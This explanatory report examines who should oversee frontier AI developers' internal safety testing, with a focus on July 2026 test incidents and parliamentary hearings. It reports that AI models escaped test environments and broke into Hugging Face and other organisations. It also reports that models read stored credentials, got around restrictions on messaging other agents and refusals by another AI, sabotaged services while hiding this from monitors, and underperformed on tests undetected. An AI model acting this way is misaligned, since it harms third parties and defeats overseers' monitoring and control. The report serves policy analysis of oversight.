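# Who should oversee frontier AI developers' internal safety testing, and how overseers gain technical competence

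## What developers test in private, and why outsiders are asked to check it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone do serious harm, whether it stays within the limits people set for it, and whether the company's protections hold. This internal safety testing happens largely out of public view. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them, interprets the scores and decides what to publish. Many researchers and legislators, and some of the developers, now want somebody outside the company's management to check this work. This report calls anyone given that task an overseer, whether a government institute, a private auditor or a parliamentary committee.

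### What the tests look for

Developers usually publish a summary of their tests, called a system card, when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four kinds of testing.

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm. OpenAI tests whether its models can help with biological and chemical weapons, hack, or speed up AI research. It compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, the published rules in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. On 322 questions about failed virology experiments, OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%. To test hacking, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and left it to find a way to break in. After 29 hours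 it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

Behaviour tests, which developers call alignment evaluations, check what a model does when nobody is asking for harm. In one test, a second AI system refuses the model permission to do something, and testers watch whether the model looks for a way around the refusal. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was more ordinary, such as an access-denied error, Sol tried to get past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

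Developers test safeguards against misuse by having people or other AI systems try to talk the model out of its refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of hacking-related attacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

Security and containment tests check whether a model can defeat the company's own defences. OpenAI had Astra try to break into 22 pieces of software resembling those in the company's internal systems, and it broke into 10, where Sol had broken into only one. The company also told Astra to sabotage a replica of its services while hiding the sabotage from monitoring software, and Astra sometimes did so undetected.

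### One model from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, the company's staff use the model, often to write code, before it is released to the public, if it ever is.

Astra's training ran through the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused parts of it for two weeks after the July break-in described below, then continued at a smaller scale under stricter controls. The people who see results during training are OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and the company's executives decide whether a run continues. By September OpenAI had come to think this was too informal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement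 learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

Astra had to pass a behaviour test before it could be deployed internally, and then went through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely. Monitoring software read the model's reasoning and actions and paged people who could stop a job. The results again stayed with the company. Internal use is also a test, and sometimes a better one than those before it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model, built for long tasks. Limited use by staff exposed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

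Outsiders join late in the testing sequence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security company, tested Astra before its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by voluntary agreement, examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. AISI concluded that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not have enough time to finish testing how Astra behaves as an agent, carrying out long tasks on its own.

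These testers supply evidence, and the company decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks OpenAI's corporate restructuring, cites court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, recalled two formal requests by the committee to delay models.

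On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra's hacking ability had reached "Critical", the highest level in the company's framework, and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later OpenAI released the model and published the system card. It has since amended the card several times. On 9 September it expanded the discussion of what its behaviour tests cannot establish, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a medical test that it had set up wrongly.

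### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Both companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full skill.

OpenAI's models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In Anthropic's case, the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, whose test environment it was using, had left the connection open. The models attacked three real organisations, apparently treating them most of the time as part of the exercise.

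The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and an independent chronology by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the Claude intrusions | Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular | Anthropic |
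| 26 May | OpenAI models in training reach the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team, at about this time | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders | OpenAI |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that models have taken over an internal software service, makes repairs and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff; the software's maker learns of the flaw | OpenAI |
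| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not yet know | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but not who was behind it | Lau and colleagues |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own models, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility | The public | Lau and colleagues |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches 141,006 past test runs and finds three incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic |
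| 27 July | Anthropic notifies those affected | Irregular and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach | Anthropic |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings | The public | Lau and colleagues |

Eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access at OpenAI and the company's public disclosure. Anthropic first warned a victim at least twelve weeks after the earliest intrusion, and the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing.

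OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that even the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what a team had seen in late May. An overseer who had questioned those leaders in early July could have received an honest but wrong answer.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that, after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions and the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report was published on 26 August, together with a separate review by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research.

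Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman has a stake in the argument, since he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers. The point is hard to dispute for Anthropic, because the company looked for such failures only after OpenAI's announcement and no victim had raised an alarm. The OpenAI case is less clear-cut. Hugging Face had caught the intruder and disclosed the intrusion on its own, and its investigators, who already had the name of an OpenAI server among their evidence, might well have traced the intrusion to OpenAI. But a victim with good security staff is a poor substitute for an overseer, and nobody outside OpenAI could see the warnings of May and June.

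In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* also reports that Claude had taken unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites, and that the White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems.

### Two problems for any overseer

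The developer knows more than the overseer. It has the model, the logs, the failed experiments and the people who remember them. An outsider sees only what the developer hands over, for as long as the developer allows. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra and got four. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The contracts for this kind of testing are rarely public, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can use them to influence an assessment's timing, scope and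 publication.

The developer also gains commercially from a favourable result, and an alarming one costs it money. When OpenAI began to suspect that Astra was at the Critical level, it delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at launch it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI reached this conclusion despite the expense, which counts against the idea that companies simply find what suits them. But when a developer concludes that a model is safe enough, an outsider cannot tell whether that conclusion is honest or just convenient.

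Under its framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July, some safety experts thought that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in might already have reached that level, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later said that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. The framework is voluntary, and no outside body had the authority to settle the dispute.

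### What evaluation can and cannot show

Even an overseer with full access and no commercial interest would have to rely on immature testing methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to get results that mean much outside the settings in which they were obtained. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that testing a product built around a model adds sources of variation, and testing many models working together adds more. Her summary was "It's a mess." Many copies of models worked together to carry out the Hugging Face break-in, and by her account testing is weakest in that setting.

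Evaluations are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A working attack on a real browser proves the ability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because better instructions or more time might have led to success. OpenAI therefore treats its capability scores as lower bounds. Scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had supplied and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

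A test score can depend as much on how answers are counted as on the model. OpenAI's threshold was 80% on a set of 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but another company could truthfully publish the lower figure.

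Behaviour is harder to test than ability, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned publicly that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. OpenAI's own experiments offer some support for this concern. When told to underperform on a test, Astra could do so without the monitoring software detecting it. This is not evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to.

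The tests still have value. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do it to pursue a long-term goal beyond that task. Conrad Stosz, who heads governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. An overseer should use these results, but should give more weight to a report that a model has a dangerous ability than to a report that it lacks one.

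### Evaluation, audit and regulation

People use "evaluate", "audit" and "regulate" loosely, and confusing them can lead to badly designed oversight. Evaluating a model means giving it questions or tasks and analysing what it does. Auditing a developer means using non-public information to check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. Regulating means setting binding rules and enforcing them with legal powers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check both claims and practices across the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because, they argue, a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. They published this proposal in January 2026, six months before an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Several of them work for organisations that might carry out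 such audits.

The July events show what evaluation, auditing and regulation can each contribute. OpenAI was already evaluating its research model when the break-in happened, and the evaluation was on course to show that the model was good at hacking. An auditor would have asked whether the test environment was as sealed as OpenAI believed, and what happened to the 27 June alert. A regulator with the right powers could have required OpenAI to report the compromise it found on 5 July, or forbidden it from resuming testing two days later.

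In September 2026 six companies signed the AI Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, at the White House. One commitment is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, so each company can choose an auditor or an evaluator. Anthropic had an outside evaluator, Irregular, in April. The intrusions began in the test environment that Irregular supplied, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed them until July.

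## Setting the remit: what is checked, and who decides what is safe enough

The AI Accord lets each company choose what its outside auditor or evaluator looks at. Anyone who designs an overseer has to first decide what it will check, because that remit determines what access, staff and powers it will need.

An overseer could check a single model before release, a developer's testing methods, the developer's compliance with its own safety framework, the adequacy of that framework, or the whole organisation, including its security and internal use of models. These remits can be compared using the incidents of July 2026.

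### What each remit would have caught in July 2026

Checking each model before release is the most familiar arrangement. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a proposal of this kind that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published on 14 July. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and a standards body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive capabilities. Such testing would have missed the research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release it. An examiner would have seen GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and had just been released, but would probably have tested it alone rather than alongside a stronger model.

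An overseer of test methods would have come closer, because it would have asked what stood between a model with orders to hack and the open internet. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's models ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity, because the company expected the test environment to contain them. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages. A reviewer could not have known about that flaw but could have objected to relying so heavily on one barrier. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, says in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". The reviewer's job would have been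 easier at Anthropic, where the internet connection was open all along and a simple check would have found it.

A compliance check compares what a developer does with what it committed to in its safety framework. In July, such a check would have had to determine whether OpenAI's prototype had already reached the Critical level, as some outside experts suspected, and so whether development should have stopped. An overseer with this remit could have demanded the test results and formed its own view.

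A company's compliance with its safety promises is only as valuable as the promises themselves. A House of Commons committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds, according to SCL, a British society for technology law. An overseer judging whether the promises are adequate would ask whether the thresholds are strict enough and whether the framework covers the right dangers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later understood that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An outsider reviewing the framework that spring might have asked how it dealt with a model that causes harm during a test without a malicious user, though that would have taken more foresight than OpenAI had.

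Only an overseer of the whole organisation could have followed the warnings from one team to the next. Metz and Stone report that, besides reaching the internet in late May, OpenAI's models were getting around restrictions on messaging other AI agents. They also report that the company now accepts that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. The remit should also cover security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

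The widest remit is also the most expensive, because it requires year-round access and people who understand computer security and company management as well as model testing. Even then, an overseer inside OpenAI in June would have had to recognise which alerts mattered, and OpenAI's own on-call staff got that wrong.

### Three gaps around internal use

Existing law covers at most part of this remit. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how four sets of rules treat models that a company uses only internally: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps and traced them all to product-safety law, where a company first develops a product and its duties begin when it sells it.

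The California and New York laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear which internal uses trigger the review. The Senate bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment does not cover a model that stays in the developer's custody.

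Another problem is that a system may be checked only once. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January. Through February the company trains it further every day, connects it to new tools and gives it new work. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company classes each change as immaterial, the company has nothing to disclose. California and New York also require a summary every quarter, which limits how much a system can change between reports but may come too late. The eight weeks between the first unauthorised internet access at OpenAI and the public disclosure would fit between two quarterly summaries.

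The last gap is a lack of information about models used only inside the company. Customers, researchers and journalists soon find faults in a released model, but they have no access to an internal one. The regulator then faces a circular problem, because it needs to know about a model before it can establish that it has the authority to ask about it. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run.

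The table gives the position that Kwon and Casper found in January 2026.

| Law or bill | Does it reach internal use? | What prompts a new check or report | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | A material change, as the developer judges it | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
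| California SB 53 | Yes, if the use is "extensive" | The end of each quarter, and the developer's own criteria in between | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, on the same wording, for models with a link to New York | The same as in California | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| Senate bill | Developers must cooperate, but the ban covers only outside release | A planned release | Code, training data and model weights, if the authority knows whom to ask |

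Neither state law gives the authority a way to verify the summaries it receives.

Better drafting would not close all of these gaps. A model that helps to write its successor is both a research project and a working tool. Any exemption for research would therefore encourage companies to label operational use as research, but having no exemption would burden real experiments. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets to protect.

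Kwon and Casper's category of internal deployment may be too narrow for the July events, because it excludes development, when a system is not yet operational. OpenAI's prototype was still being tested, so a law that closed all three gaps could arguably have missed it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, uses broader wording. It lists weak controls on "internal pre-release deployment, training and containment" among ten gaps in British safeguards, and the committee wants protections to apply while developers are still building a system.

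### Who sets the limit, who measures and who enforces

Somebody must also decide how much danger is acceptable, and no test can settle that. An evaluator may be able to estimate how much a model helps a novice grow a virus, but whether the public should bear that risk in exchange for a better research tool is a political question.

In a plan published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and colleagues propose separating the main functions of oversight in both structure and funding. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and co-author Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the US standards institute, NIST. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure and lend engineers to build it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that develops AI benchmarks.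 Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

The split is meant to limit conflicts of interest. A common remedy is to give public representatives a majority on the overseer's board, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because those representatives' interests can shift over time. Their plan puts company money where it should do least harm, though it could still do some, since whoever builds the test environment affects the results. The fault in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for months, and evaluators who depended on industry-built tools would need the skill to check them. The plan also settles who pays for the specifications but doesn't name anyone to write them.

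The Commons committee proposes that ministers decide which risks society should accept because they, unlike scientists at a testing institute, answer to Parliament for their decisions. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting requirements. This division fits the way AISI already works. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, AISI declined early on to designate any system as "safe" or to take responsibility for release decisions.

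It is hard to turn a minister's decision into something that AISI can measure. If the policy is "no serious help with biological weapons", someone has to turn it into a threshold, such as 31% on a set of virology questions. Whoever sets that threshold makes a large part of the decision about what is safe enough, and under the committee's plan that would probably be AISI. For the division between ministers and AISI to mean much, ministers would at least have to approve the threshold in public.

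### The case for a single body

Two months earlier, another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reached a different answer. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) complains that many British regulators each deal with some of the harms from AI but none co-ordinates the work, so people who are harmed may get no redress. The committee wants one statutory body to write codes of practice, oversee AI companies, monitor harms and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

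Another reason to combine functions is that few governments could find enough technical staff for two separate bodies. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes AISI as the regulator because it already has the technical expertise. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

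Speed also matters. In July, the Hugging Face break-in began only four days after OpenAI resumed testing. That might well have been too little time for an institute to persuade a regulator and for the regulator then to consult a minister.

Supporters of separation can fairly reply that it need not slow decisions, because ministers can set limits in advance and the law can allow a regulator to act on AISI's evidence the same day. Their reply on staffing is weaker. A separate regulator could require independent verification and use AISI's results instead of running its own tests, but it would still need specialists who can tell when the evidence is poor. The human rights committee complained about harms that fall between regulators, which is a stronger argument for having one place to turn to than for having the same people set a limit, test against it and punish breaches.

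If the body that tests models also approves them, it has a reason to play down later evidence that a model it approved is dangerous, because that evidence would expose its mistake. Developers may also be less open with an institute that can penalise them. This matters a great deal while AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, and would matter less if the law guaranteed it access. The case is therefore strongest for having different people do the testing and decide what risk is acceptable. Testing and enforcement could be more closely combined once access is compulsory.

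Britain is already mixing the functions of setting standards and evaluating models. At the end of November, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion, and offered companies AISI's help in evaluating their models.

### Fixed rules and principles

A fixed rule specifies exactly what a developer must do, such as report a serious incident within 72 hours. A principle sets a result, such as preventing serious harm, and leaves the developer to show that it has achieved it. The Commons committee recommends both targeted rules for known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It would also require developers of high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims.

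Kwon and Casper set out the trade-off in deciding when internal use of a model should trigger legal duties. The law could set a threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run the model. An inspector could verify that from records, and a company would find it hard to game, but the threshold might cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one that needs little computing power. Alternatively, the law could ask whether the company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. Those questions relate more directly to the danger, but the regulator would depend on the company for the answers.

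Most of the expertise that rules require goes into drafting them, because much can depend on a detail. For example, a rule that set a threshold for biological-weapons know-how but didn't specify how to count refusals would have let OpenAI choose whether Astra fell above or below it. Experts also have to revise rules as models become too capable for the existing tests. Between revisions, staff with fairly ordinary training can enforce the rules.

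An overseer needs expertise every time it applies a principle. To enforce a duty to prevent harm, it would have had to decide whether OpenAI was right that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. For that, it needs its own staff who can attack the safeguards and notice which tests are missing. Without them, it would tend to accept whatever the developer submitted. The EU's code of practice already comes close to this, since it lets developers define their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk.

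Principles can also leave companies unsure what the law requires. A Commons committee that studied AI in finance accepted that detailed rules are hard to write for a fast-moving technology. But it found that the current approach, in which regulators apply existing rules to AI, gives firms "little practical clarity" (The Independent, *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*).

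Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, rather than a model at a single point in time. This suits models that keep changing, and it requires less of the overseer than judging every new safety argument. But a sound process can still pass a dangerous model. Nguyen and colleagues also want any new body to state openly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

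A new overseer with few specialists could begin with fixed rules about things an inspector can see, such as registering large internal models, keeping logs, reporting escapes and stopping tests after a breach. It could start judging whether safeguards are adequate as it recruits people able to do so. If a rule had barred OpenAI from resuming testing in July until an outsider had inspected its repairs, the inspector would have needed to understand network security, which is a much more common skill than evaluating frontier models.

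## Oversight by parliaments and legislatures

A legislature would have to pass rules like these, and it can also investigate a developer's testing directly. Its members can call witnesses, demand documents, question ministers and publish what they learn, all without waiting for a new law. Unlike institutes and auditors, they answer to voters. But they have many other subjects to cover, and few could interpret a model's test results without expert help.

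### Powers to compel witnesses and papers

In Britain, select committees do most of this work. They are small cross-party groups of MPs that each follow a department or a subject. The House of Commons gives them the power to send for people, papers and records, but they usually invite witnesses and issue a formal summons only when somebody refuses. The penalty for ignoring a summons is weak. The Commons can declare a person in contempt, but it has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned a non-member since 1880. When the political strategist Dominic Cummings refused to appear before a committee in 2018, the House admonished him the following year but took no further action.

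A parliamentary committee's summons has no force outside the United Kingdom. The committee can call the leaders of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and the British staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offices there, but it can't compel a chief executive in San Francisco. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook repeatedly declined to appear before the Commons digital committee, which could only threaten to summon him the next time he entered the country.

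Witnesses have no right to withhold papers from a committee on grounds of commercial confidentiality, and parliamentary privilege stops the courts from penalising MPs for what they publish. In November 2018 the head of an American software company that was suing Facebook visited London with access to internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The digital committee ordered him to hand them over and published many of them the next month. This unusual use of the power depended on someone with access to the documents happening to be in London.

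Committees have less power over the government. They can ask a minister for papers, but only a vote of the whole House can compel the minister to provide them, and a government with a majority can usually defeat such a vote. Civil servants, including AISI's staff, give evidence on behalf of their ministers. The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months and can reject every recommendation.

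Congressional committees in the United States have stronger powers. They can subpoena testimony and documents, and refusing is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, which is easy to show when Congress is considering AI bills. Trade secrets are not exempt here either, although committees often agree to read sensitive documents in private. Subpoenas can be hard to enforce because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so an administration friendly to a company can let a refusal go unpunished, and a civil lawsuit can outlast the two-year Congress that began it. Most frontier developers are American, so Congress can subpoena their executives and records, but it cannot compel a Chinese developer with no American presence to comply.

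The New York City Council questioned AI companies under oath in October 2026, but its subpoena power did not bring in all of them. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city subpoenaed its owner, SpaceX.

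The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies that did attend to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders whom the company had not chosen. According to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026), Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, which leaves the judgement with OpenAI. Menin also pressed for a figure for the risk of catastrophe. Google's Alice Friend said that there was no scientific basis rigorous enough for precise probabilities, which may be true. An oath makes lying risky for witnesses, but it can't make them commit to anything or provide information that nobody has.

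### Asking ministers

The British government already has some of the information legislators want, because AISI has tested many of the models, but ministers decide how much to share. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. According to another written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* pages, AISI had tested more than 30 models, and its findings lead to changes before release. An MP could not tell from these answers which companies had refused access, what AISI had found or which models had changed.

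Questioning a minister in person works better, because members can follow up. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript from February, shows Shami Chakrabarti, a member of the House of Lords, asking Narayan which regulators could block an AI system from being deployed. He named one area, the legal conditions on automated decisions, and said that most other regulation checks compliance after release. She then said that Britain has no real system of prior approval, and he did not dispute it. In September, the committee concluded in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release that poses unacceptable risks.

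The Hugging Face break-in prompted a letter. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan with four questions about it. As the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) records, she asked:

- what the government thought the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework;
- what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether they were adequate;
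- what ministers had discussed with developers about containing their models, and how confident they were in the developers' tests before deployment;
- whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering new legal requirements.

These are good policy questions, but a minister could answer all four without revealing anything about OpenAI's testing. Onwurah did not ask whether AISI had examined any of the models involved, or when it learned of the break-in. Her question about tests before deployment also does not cover the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to deploy that model. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she meant to publish it. No published reply is easy to find, though Narayan may have sent one.

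### The hearings behind "Guardrails for growth"

Another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, got part of the answer in October. It had spent the first half of the year on a different subject. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* describes an inquiry into costs and opportunities for firms and workers. The three hearings it lists between April and July included witnesses from a bank, manufacturers, trade unions and Microsoft, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

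The Business and Trade Committee struggled to arrange a meeting even with AISI. In a letter to AISI's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complains that a request for a meeting in July went unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences.

On 22 September, after many public warnings from AI researchers and executives, the committee wrote to the four developers. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee asked whether they would accept compulsory independent testing and compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by AI systems and loss of human control. All four sent executives to a hearing on 13 October. Four former employees and several senior officials also gave evidence.

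The companies publicly disagreed about regulation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith said safety rules should be mandatory, and OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said some should be, starting with incident reporting. When asked whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Google DeepMind's Owen Larter said his company's priority was to work on standards. Meta's Rob Sherman pointed to Britain's existing regulators.

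AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, to which AISI belongs, confirmed that the whole regime is voluntary for now. This partly answers Onwurah's question about voluntary commitments, but leaves open whether ministers think they are sufficient.

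MPs also asked what would happen if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or AISI warned that a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI said they would act on such a warning. Anthropic said it would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. OpenAI said it could halt training or release, but Duff Gordon added that it does not always control models that other companies host. These answers were an improvement on 2023, when a House of Lords committee asked Larter, then at Microsoft, and Sherman whether they could recall an unsafe model. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reports that Sherman talked about responsible use and Larter did not respond.

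The former employees said things that the executives would not. SCL reports that they questioned the industry's safety culture and described how commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives discourage staff from speaking up. Parliamentary privilege prevents a company from suing a witness over evidence given to a committee, but a witness with shares in a former employer may still have a lot to lose.

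Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. It may well be, but the committee could not check it without the test results, the standard the model had failed, and GPT-6 Astra's results for comparison. MPs could have demanded those papers from OpenAI's London office, but they could not be certain of getting them from California, and they would then have needed specialists to interpret them.

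Byrne was not neutral either. According to Infobae, he told Wired that he wanted the hearing to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. But the admissions by de Zoete and Little concern the legal position and do not depend on how Byrne framed the hearing.

### A parliamentary committee that sees secrets

Unlike ordinary select committees, which work mostly in public, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has routine access to classified material. Parliament created it by the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and strengthened it by the Justice and Security Act 2013. Its nine members come from both Houses, which appoint them from the prime minister's nominees. It oversees the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with some intelligence work elsewhere in government. It can normally examine only operations that are over and of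 significant national interest. Agency heads must supply the information it requests unless a minister vetoes disclosure, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports before Parliament sees them.

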